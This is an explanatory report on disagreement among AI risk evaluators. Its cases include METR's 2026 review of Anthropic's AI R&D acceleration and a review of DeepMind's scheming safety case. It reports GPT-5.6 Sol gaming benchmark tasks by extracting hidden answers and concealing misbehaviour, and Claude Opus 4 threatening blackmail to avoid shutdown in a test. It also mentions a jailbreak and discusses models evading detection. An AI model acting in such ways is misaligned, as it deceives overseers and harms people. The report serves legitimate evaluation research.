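# Resolving Disagreement Among AI Risk Evaluators and Auditors

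## What AI risk evaluators disagree about

AI risk evaluation means assessing what harm an AI system could do, and how likely and serious that harm is. Companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, test new models before release and increasingly let outsiders test them too. Each assessor reaches a verdict, such as that the risk is very low or that the model is not safe to release. Verdicts on the same model often conflict. A developer may disagree with its outside reviewer, two outside reviewers may disagree with each other, and members of the same team may disagree among themselves.

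AI risk evaluators disagree about both facts and values. Factual disagreements are about what is true or how probable something is. Value disagreements are about what counts as harm, how bad it is, whom a company may expose to it, and how much risk is acceptable. Another test can in principle settle a factual disagreement, but it can't reconcile two people who already expect the same result and differ over how much risk to tolerate. In practice the two kinds are mixed, and evaluators can argue for a long time about a number when they actually disagree about values.

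### Who assesses, and what they write

The developer's own safety team has the fullest access to a model and usually assesses it first. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a conflict of interest, because the company also wants capability, speed and market position, and its managers may press the safety team to narrow its questions or sign off early. Colleagues outside the team may then review its work. Some companies have written rules for the steps that follow. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's rulebook for catastrophic risk, has separate sections on risk report procedures, redaction (the removal of non-public information before publication) and external review.

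Contracted evaluators are outsiders who work under an agreement with the developer. One prominent example is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which takes no payment for its evaluations but accepts free access to models. Contracted evaluators' access to a company's internal information varies widely. Anthropic let METR's researchers review internal data and interview staff for an analysis METR published in November 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

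Government institutes, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test models before release, with the developers' consent. So far, auditors with a legal duty to check a company exist mainly in legislation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) noted that lawmakers in Illinois and New York were considering annual third-party audits. The EU's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but does not require it, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

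Researchers can evaluate a model without the developer's permission, but they then see only what any customer sees. METR sometimes works this way, and lists its evaluations of the Chinese DeepSeek models under "no company involvement". Brundage and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, most outside evaluators of any kind had the same access as ordinary users.

Brundage and colleagues define an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. In an audit, a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims to give assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. An evaluator is therefore anyone who tests a system or reviews the evidence about its risks, and a third-party auditor is an outside evaluator who checks the developer's claims or practices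 to give such assurance.

Developers publish a "system card" with most new models, which describes the model and summarises test results. A risk report is a more ambitious document in which a developer argues, with evidence, how much risk its models pose. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI, welcomes Anthropic's risk reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Outsiders do sometimes review them, as METR (2026) did with one section of Anthropic's February 2026 report. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers of safety-critical systems developed the format, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates its use in the nuclear industry to 1965. These engineers treat a safety case as a document to keep revising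 until the system is switched off.

### From a test to a verdict

A verdict comes at the end of a chain of judgements, and two competent assessors can part at any link.

Evaluators may disagree about which harms are in scope. Brundage and colleagues compared company policies, the frontier AI laws of California and New York, and the EU's Code of Practice. All of them fully cover information security, but only the EU code fully covers misuse and unintended behaviour. Company policies and the EU code partly cover emotional dependence on chatbots and AI-assisted self-harm, while the two state laws omit them. An assessor using the California law could therefore pass a model that one using the EU code would fault, even if both agree about how it behaves. Brundage and colleagues themselves exclude slow structural effects, such as the loss of skills across a society that relies on AI. Deciding which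 harms to include is mostly a value judgment, although whether a given system caused a given harm is a factual question.

The next step is measurement, where each result depends on the set-up that produced it. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports how models' performance on a set of hacking exercises changed with the budget of tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) allowed for each task. The researchers estimated the length of task, in the working time of a human expert, at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For the most capable models, that length rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. On a health benchmark, by contrast, every model levelled off early. Two laboratories could therefore test the same model on the same hacking tasks, make no mistakes, and report figures that differ by a factor of seven. The right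 budget depends on what the assessor is trying to learn, since a petty criminal and a foreign intelligence service, for example, would not spend the same amount.

Short deadlines also limit what evaluators can measure. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model before release. NPR reported that SecureBio narrowed its assessment and then got only four days. According to a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

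### Three scores for one model

Evaluators who accept the same test runs still have to decide what counts as a success. A June 2026 evaluation by METR shows how much that decision can affect the result.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks the 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes successfully half the time. METR estimates it by giving the model a suite of software tasks and fitting a curve that relates the model's success to the time a skilled person needs for each task. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the suite, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software set-up. Cheating here means that a model raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task rules out. In one task,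 GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR then calculated the horizon in three ways.

| What METR did with the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted them as failures (its standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded them | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

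The lowest figure puts the model roughly level with Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The highest is nearly seven working weeks.

There is a case for each treatment. Marking a run that ends in cheating as a failure makes sense because the model has not demonstrated the skill under test, but this may understate its ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting the attempts as successes credits real ingenuity, which matters to anyone worried about hacking, but it also equates exploiting a leak in the test with finishing a week of engineering. Discarding the attempts, which seems neutral, is arguably the worst option because it left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. Long tasks were already scarce, with only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks taking a person eight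 hours or more when METR (2026) described it in January. This lack of data produced the absurd upper bound of 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a second evaluator using different instructions might have had a different or smaller problem. Whether a particular run broke the rules is a factual question, but how to count that run is only partly factual, because it also depends on what the assessor wants the score to represent.

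### What a score implies

METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, that it would not enable fully automated AI research, and that it fell short of the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's own safety framework. A threshold is a level of capability or risk that triggers a stated response. METR based this verdict on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. An assessor who put less trust in figures supplied by the developer could therefore accept everything METR measured and still not accept its conclusion.

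The step from a result to a claim about the world is factual, but the evidence for it is often thin. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that results on METR's tasks are almost no evidence of whether AI will replace human workers. Every task can be scored automatically, none involves working with or against other agents, few penalise mistakes, and resources are rarely tight. METR had itself published these differences from real work, so the disagreement is over how much they matter. One response is to make narrower claims. AISI reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 percent of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, but limited the claim to its own testing set-up, 2.5 million tokens per task, and tasks similar to those in its suite. That wording is hard to fault, but it leaves the reader to work out what a real attacker could do.

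Tests of misbehaviour raise the same difficulty more sharply. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic gave several models access to the emails of a fictional user who was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, described how the researchers had closed off the model's other options one by one. AISI researchers complained in a report that July that studies of this type often lack hypotheses and control conditions, and that people read too much into them. Researchers who run such tests agree with these critics about what the models wrote, but answer that the tests show what a model can do under specific circumstances, even if they do not prove that it will do so in ordinary use.

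In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR observed that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour. METR found this reassuring in one respect, because if OpenAI could detect and report these tendencies, it would probably also detect worse ones, such as a systematic pursuit of power. METR added that it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. This reasoning is defensible, but it means that high and low rates of visible misbehaviour can each support either comfort or alarm. METR thinks evaluators could tell which is warranted only with deep access to a company's internal systems.

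### How probable, and how much is too much

After judging what a system can do, assessors estimate how probable serious harm is. Bommasani and colleagues note that experts disagree on the probability of severe harm from AI, and since the worst outcomes have not happened, there is no record of how often they occur. The question is still factual, and assessors sometimes answer it differently simply because they have different evidence. In April 2026, AISI needed six hours of expert work to find a "universal jailbreak" for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a technique that would let users get round the model's safeguards against hacking requests. OpenAI replied that it had fixed the problem and that its own campaigns of outside testing confirmed this, but AISI was unable to test the final version properly. OpenAI could therefore rate the risk as low based on tests that AISI could not confirm.

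Someone must then decide whether the risk is acceptable, which is a value judgement. The GPT-5.5 case shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether a disagreement is about facts or values. Shakeel Hashim's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (Transformer, 2026) judged the model's hacking ability similar to that of Anthropic's Mythos, or slightly worse. Anthropic was holding Mythos back from the public, while OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with safeguards. OpenAI may have had more confidence in its safeguards, which would be a difference of fact, or it may have been willing to accept more risk. The article separately objected that no frontier developer should be the one to decide.

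People who agree on facts and values may still disagree because they read a threshold differently. In April 2026, Anthropic issued a clearer definition of its threshold for AI research capability after readers pointed out that the wording could be plainer.

These labels are approximate, and some philosophers hold that values enter the factual steps too, through the choice of how much evidence is enough.

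### The release rule

Elementary decision theory shows how a difference in values alone can split two assessors. Let *p* be the probability that a model is unsafe. Releasing an unsafe model costs *H*, and withholding a safe one costs *D*, which takes in lost revenue and also whatever good the model would have done. Treat the two correct decisions as costless. Release then has an expected cost of *pH*, and withholding has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*D*. Release is the cheaper course when

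*pH* < (1 − *p*)*D*, or, rearranged, *p* < *D*/(*D* + *H*).

Two assessors who have studied the same evidence and both put *p* at 3 percent can still reach opposite verdicts if they disagree about how bad each mistake would be. Suppose the first thinks that releasing an unsafe model would be 99 times as bad as withholding a safe one. With *H* = 99*D*, her threshold is 1/100, or 1 percent, so she refuses. In units of *D*, her expected loss is 2.97 from release and 0.97 from withholding. The second thinks that releasing an unsafe model would be 9 times as bad, so his threshold is 1/10, or 10 percent, and he approves. His expected loss is 0.27 from release and still 0.97 from withholding.

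More research would help if it moved *p* outside the range of 1 to 10 percent. At half a percent both of them would be satisfied, and at 15 percent both would refuse. If *p* stays within that range, they will still disagree, and the crux (a question whose answer would change the mind of at least one side) is the ratio of *H* to *D*.

The rule fits real cases poorly for two reasons. First, nobody knows *p*. If an assessor can defend any figure from 0.5 to 15 percent, the rule favors release at 0.5 percent and refusal at 15 percent, whichever of the two thresholds she holds. Second, the rule adds up losses as if one person bore them all. The developer and its customers bear much of *D*, while *H* may fall on people who never used the model and had no say in its release. Two assessors could agree on the size of *D* and *H* and still disagree about whether the developer and its customers may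 impose *H* on others.

People can handle conflicting verdicts in five broad ways. They can look for better evidence and agree on shared methods, which suits disputes over measurement, scoring and inference. They can use aggregation, which combines the assessors' judgements into one by a stated rule. They can use adjudication, in which a person or body with authority settles the dispute. They can use pluralism, which means keeping several assessments side by side and publishing the dissent. If the dispute is over how much risk to accept and who should bear it, they can put that question to the public or its representatives.

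## The 2026 dispute between METR and Anthropic over automated research

METR reviewed Anthropic's claims about automated research twice in 2026, in May and in November. Both times it accepted the company's estimate of the catastrophic risk but rejected part of the argument behind it. Automated research means AI systems doing work that scientists and engineers now do, including building the next AI system. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that if AI greatly speeds up AI development, extreme and risky capabilities could emerge suddenly.

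### The February report and its survey

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any domain. It relied on a survey of 16 of its staff, who judged whether the model had reached the company's threshold for research ability. Five first gave answers that did not rule this out, and Anthropic asked them further questions. One person never answered directly. The lowest probability that respondents could choose was "under 50 percent".

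Asking staff has some merit because they use the models on real research every day, while automatically scored tests leave out much of what research involves, a criticism Witkin made of METR's own tasks. But a respondent who put the chance at 1 percent and one who put it at 45 percent would have given the same answer, and for a catastrophic risk that difference could decide whether a model is fit to release. Following up only with people who gave worrying answers also biases the result, because they may change a "perhaps" to a "no", while nobody who first said "no" is asked to reconsider.

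METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the small sample, the coarse answers and the framing of the questions. It cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from such surveys, meaning probabilities that match how often claims turn out to be true. METR also found that Anthropic had mistakenly counted one missing answer as negative.

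METR's other main objection was to Anthropic's argument itself, which addressed whether a model could automate research. METR replied that AI might substantially speed up AI research well before it could do the whole job, and that this speed-up could also contribute to a catastrophe. For example, a company whose researchers work twice as fast with AI has not automated research, but it may reach dangerous capabilities much sooner than its safety plans assume. By November, the dispute was mainly about this objection.

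### Agreement without adequate evidence

METR gives separate grades for the adequacy of the information, the rigour of the analysis and its own agreement with the claim, and it sorts the problems it finds into three levels of severity. The separate grades let a reviewer accept a conclusion and still fail the argument for it. METR did this in May, when it agreed that the risk was very low but found significant issues with both the information and the analysis. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report.

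METR agreed because of evidence from elsewhere. Its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 indicated that the model could not do research in key domains, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any of them. Some of this evidence came from the months after the model's release, so a reviewer who had to decide on release day could not have used it. The absence of public reports is also weaker evidence about AI research than about other fields, because AI companies do much of that research in private.

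Because Anthropic planned to revise the public report in response, METR published two reviews, one of the report it had received and another that anticipated the changes. The updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, repeated METR's main objection that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR also recommended that Anthropic survey more people, offer finer-grained answer options, and report other evidence that could give earlier warning of progress.

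METR's reviews of Anthropic's other risk arguments varied in depth. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered "sabotage risk", the risk that a model acting on its own contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic called this risk very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR read the drafts with and without redactions and agreed with that assessment. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report for Opus 4.6, again using non-public material from Anthropic. It added its own time-horizon measurements and preliminary results from several unreleased evaluations.

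The October 2026 review of Anthropic's argument about misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was much less extensive. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. A reviewer who sees only the developer's report can find gaps in the reasoning but can do little to check the facts.

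### The public and private versions of the August report

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August. According to ai.rud.is' commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report ran to 186 pages, covered February to July, and rated the risk from automated research as low, with noticeably less conviction than before. Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to measure improvement. The commentary treats "low" as unchanged from February, but the February claim that METR reviewed was "very low".

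By this time Anthropic was saying that AI made its research significantly faster, though it did not yet believe that the research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that the company merged into its products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR had already published a note whose title called it plausible that the "uplift" to Anthropic's researchers was more than twofold. Uplift to researchers is different from faster progress for the company, however, because a researcher who writes code three times as fast may still spend most of the week waiting for experiments to run.

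Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report that was less definite about the factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate was just under two and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low. Anthropic then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public sentence therefore fairly stated the company's best guess, but it left out how close that guess was to two and that Anthropic thought the true factor might already be higher than two.

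METR published its objection on 5 November in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two findings are compatible, because an early warning is useful only if it comes while the danger is still low.

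METR did its own calculations with the private data and, according to Brinsa, found that one leading indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The Associated Press story *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* also reports METR's broader judgement that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration at the time. METR has the stronger argument about the wording, because 1.97 is only 1.5 percent below two and nobody can measure research speed that precisely.

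### How METR estimated the acceleration

On the same day, METR published the results of a much larger investigation. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic supplied internal benchmark scores, data on training compute (the processing power used to train models), staff numbers and spending on AI agents. In a few cases it withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR neither asked for nor received the chance to test the unreleased models itself.

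The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the scores of successive Anthropic models rose before and after October 2025. It included models that Anthropic had never released, dating each by when it became available to most employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these models finished training between July and October 2026. An outsider without data on these models would see slower progress at Anthropic than METR did.

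| What the figure measures | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement of Anthropic's pace in October 2026, relative to March 2024–October 2025 | about 2 times | 1.3 to 3 times would not surprise METR |
| Growth of AECI scores since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 times (95% confidence interval) |
| The same growth under other choices of analysis | – | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
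| Growth when METR included all developers' models | 1.4 times | – |
| Anthropic's own figure, published with its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 times | – |
| How much more productive staff thought AI made them in October 2026 | about 12 times | – |

The confidence interval around 1.9 is narrower than the real uncertainty. As Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. Changing those assumptions produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean that Anthropic has hardly sped up, while 2.9 would mean that it now makes almost three years of its earlier progress in one year.

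Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations for the gap reflected in the figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the apparent acceleration is measurement error.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's data included newer, unreleased models. This is a simpler explanation for the gap between Anthropic's 1.7 and METR's 1.9, and more data can settle this kind of difference.

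METR treated the polls of Anthropic's staff as very weak evidence. Employees voted informally on Slack, with little thought, and the polls measured individual productivity, which is a poor guide to a whole company's progress. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas, but some of those ideas will fail and others will have to wait for computing power.

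### How much of the acceleration came from AI

A company can speed up for reasons other than AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought other causes besides AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic employee said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, but it described this figure as substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the matter.

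METR also looked for bottlenecks that might slow progress over the next 12 months, such as shortages of data or of computing power for experiments. It found no evidence of significant ones, but had little confidence in this finding because its understanding changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. METR's overall estimate could be too high, because the index favours tasks with checkable answers, which may exaggerate progress on messier work, and because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. The estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and the index had at times understated how much models' real-world impact was growing.

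METR's researchers had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research tends to bring diminishing returns and AI progress had depended on ever more computing power. After seeing the internal evidence, most of those who worked on the project thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though the published assessment records that disagreement and considerable uncertainty remained within the team. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who described the investigation as her colleagues' work, went further than the team's published verdict on the July models. Based on her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's policy, she said the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed already. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary by thezvi, includes her remark. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement,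 in which AI systems build ever better successors.

### The redactions and Anthropic's reply

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether a finding depended on it. Anthropic let METR publish its broad conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions covered the detailed description of the data METR saw and METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. They also limited how precisely METR could state its estimates of the acceleration.

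METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but acknowledged that readers would still have to rely on its judgement much more than was ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied the same day in a post that ETV Bharat reproduced. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He thought Anthropic was right to make the redactions, but said it was still weighing the pros and cons.

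The safety reason is serious, because publishing a training method that has doubled one company's pace could also double its competitors' pace. But the company would also have a commercial reason to hide the same details, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Outsiders can't tell which reason explains any given redaction.

Thezvi takes METR to be implying that the published figures are only the part of its case it was allowed to share, and that the full case, including the redacted evidence, is stronger. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. Seeing that evidence could therefore make some experts more convinced of the conclusion and others less.

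### Which disagreements were settled

METR and Anthropic came closest to settling their disagreements about facts. METR identified the miscounted survey answer by checking Anthropic's summary against the responses. Anthropic's published figures for the pace of progress rose from at least 1.5 in September to 1.7 with Haiku 5.5, and METR's estimate of 1.9 used still newer models. Access to internal data was the main reason they got this far, because the public record did not show how the unreleased models performed. The remaining uncertainty is large, but METR and Anthropic largely share it. How much of the acceleration came from AI is still an open question both inside and outside Anthropic.

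The disagreements about inference had mixed results. METR and Anthropic never agreed that the February survey supported the February conclusion. Later evidence made the conclusion credible anyway, and the argument soon moved on as new models appeared in 2026. In August, both organisations knew that the central estimate was just below two, but they disagreed about how to describe it. Anthropic reported that it was below two, while METR wanted readers to know how close to two it was.

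The meaning of the threshold is harder to settle. Measuring "dramatic acceleration" requires a number and a baseline. In its August report, Anthropic used a factor of two and compared the speed of its research with what it would be without AI. METR's main estimate in November compared Anthropic's progress with its own past progress. A rough calculation shows how much the results can differ between these two baselines.

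Suppose that Anthropic's pace is now *g* times its past pace, that AI accounts for a share *s* of the increase, and that AI contributed nothing to the past pace. Without AI, the company would now move at 1 + (1 − *s*)(*g* − 1) times its past pace. The speed-up due to AI is therefore

*g* / [1 + (1 − *s*)(*g* − 1)].

On METR's central figures, *g* = 2 and *s* = 0.8, Anthropic moves at twice its past pace. Without AI it would move at 1.2 times that pace, so AI makes it about 1.67 times as fast. With *s* still at 0.8, the speed-up from AI reaches two only when *g* is about 2.7, which is within the range that would not surprise METR. If AI was already helping before October 2025, as it probably was to some degree, the speed-up from AI is larger than the formula gives. Until Anthropic's policy states whether to compare its current pace with its past pace or with its pace without AI, two assessors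 could accept all of METR's estimates and still disagree about whether the company had crossed a twofold threshold.

METR's estimate of about two is for October, while its verdict on the threshold concerned the models of 15 July. This difference in dates helps explain why METR called a crossing in July only "plausible". It also means that even a firm finding for October would not prove Anthropic's August report wrong.

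METR and Anthropic had little open disagreement about how much risk is acceptable. Both called the catastrophic risk from the July models low. METR's published findings covered the size of the risk and whether it had passed the threshold, but not whether Anthropic was entitled to run it. Others raised that question. Thezvi saw the same estimates as grounds for stopping the AI companies altogether. Anthropic's own chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down, while METR's researchers were working inside his company. McCandlish also made a value judgement in defending the redactions, weighing the public's ability to check the evidence against the danger of helping competitors.

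No outside body had authority over either question. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not done so when that report appeared. McCandlish promised in his reply to METR that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the company would be judging for itself whether it had crossed its own threshold.

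## Settling disagreement with better evidence and shared methods

The most hopeful view is that assessors disagree mostly about facts and will disagree less as they share evidence. The dispute between METR and Anthropic partly supports this, since access to internal data brought their estimates closer without either changing its mind about how much risk is tolerable.

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, analyses arguments about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast. It notes that people on opposite sides of the debate remain divided although both sides want AI to benefit humanity and avoid catastrophe, and it sorts their premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Evidence bears directly on factual and causal premises, and people can remove a definitional dispute by agreeing on what a word means, but neither method can settle the moral premises.

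*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives more direct support. Many participants thought an AI catastrophe very unlikely but still found their own forecasts worryingly high. One wrote that a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying should lead to the same policy response as a 25 percent chance. If people who disagree this much about the probability would act alike, their disagreement probably doesn't come from different values.

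Treating a dispute as factual until the evidence shows otherwise is also useful in practice, because a developer that attributes a critic's objection to a different tolerance for risk has an excuse not to run the test the critic asked for.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved a theorem that formalizes this hope. It concerns two people who start with the same prior, the probabilities they assign before seeing any evidence. Each then learns something different and updates to a new probability, called a posterior. If their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the two posteriors, both know that both know them, and so on without end.

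The proof is short. List all the ways the world could be. Each person's information divides this list into groups of possibilities that she cannot tell apart. Let *A* be the event that a model is dangerous, and suppose it is common knowledge that the first person gives *A* the probability *a* and the second gives it *b*. Let *M* be the smallest event that is common knowledge between them. *M* consists of whole groups from the first person's division, and in each of those groups her probability for *A* is *a*, since otherwise her figure would not be common knowledge. Adding up the groups gives

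*P*(*A* and *M*) = *a* × *P*(*M*).

*M* also consists of whole groups from the second person's division, so the same sum gives *P*(*A* and *M*) = *b* × *P*(*M*). Therefore *a* = *b*.

Two evaluators can reach agreement by exchanging their probabilities, without showing each other their evidence. Suppose both start with a 10 percent probability that a model is dangerous, and each runs a different test. A dangerous model would fail either test 80 percent of the time, and a safe one 20 percent of the time. The model fails the first evaluator's test and passes the second's, so the first evaluator's probability rises to 31 percent and the second's falls to 2.7 percent. If they now exchange only these two numbers, each can work out what result the other saw. The two results are equally strong and point in opposite directions, so, if the tests are independent, both evaluators return to 10 percent.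 In more complicated cases one exchange may not be enough, but the economists John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that people who keep announcing their revised probabilities will agree after a finite number of rounds, provided there are finitely many possibilities to tell apart.

Persistent disagreement therefore means that at least one of the theorem's assumptions is false. The assessors may not know each other's real probabilities, which is likely when one publishes only "low" or "very low". One assessor may doubt that the other reasons well or reports honestly, and so give the other's figure little weight. They may be judging different events, as METR and Anthropic were when they measured acceleration from different baselines. Or they may have started from different priors. If the second evaluator had begun at 1 percent, the same exchange would have left her at 10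 percent and him at 1 percent, and neither would have made a mistake.

The assumption of a common prior is stronger than it looks, because it covers the reliability of each test as well as the likelihood of danger. In February, METR and Anthropic had the same 16 survey answers but disagreed about how strong that evidence was. In Aumann's terms, this is a difference in priors, and more surveys of the same kind would not have removed it. For events that have never happened, such as an AI catastrophe, assessors have no past cases to bring their priors closer together.

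The theorem is more useful for explaining why assessors disagree than for predicting whether they will agree. Access to data helps when assessors have different evidence, and agreed definitions help when they are judging different events. Neither helps much when assessors start from different priors. Each method below is meant to address one or more of these sources of disagreement.

### Reviewing a safety case claim by claim

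A safety case makes disagreement easier to locate because its author has to write the argument down. Reviewers break the argument into claims and examine the evidence and reasoning behind each one. They look for defeaters, which are reasons a claim could fail, and either answer each defeater or record it as a remaining doubt. METR did something similar when it graded Anthropic's reports item by item.

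Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, tried the method on a published argument about Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scheming means covertly pursuing aims that the developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm this way. Write *H* for the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, *S* for stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and *A* for situational awareness, which is roughly a model's knowledge of what it is and what setting it is in. The argument then has two premises:

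*H* requires both *S* and *A*.
Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks *S* or lacks *A*.

It follows that the model lacks *H*. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise, which already narrows the dispute.

Six reviewers spent about a day a week on the safety case for three months, or roughly four person-months. Each began by reading it alone and listing concerns, so that they would not influence each other's first impressions. The team then examined what the case covered and what decision it supported, built its own model of the system, and worked out ways in which severe harm could arise. Two members took one premise each, wrote down defeaters for every step, and criticised each other's lists. For each piece of evidence, the reviewers asked whether it was more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. Finally, they wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety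 case does not justify deployment.

Many of the reviewers' findings were about missing definitions. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the case, and had written elsewhere that society should decide which harms are severe. The reviewers could not test the claim without a definition, so they defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use by some DeepMind staff or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether DeepMind had used the document to decide on deployment or had written it only as research.

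The reviewers then challenged the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. DeepMind had supported this premise by claiming that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled humans from doing severe harm. Barrett and colleagues answered with two accidents that involved no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

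CrowdStrike is the better example, since Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. DeepMind could also reply that both incidents were accidents, while its claim was about deliberate sabotage, which controls might catch more often. But the examples show that ordinary controls sometimes let a very damaging change through, and DeepMind had offered little evidence to the contrary beyond an analogy with human employees.

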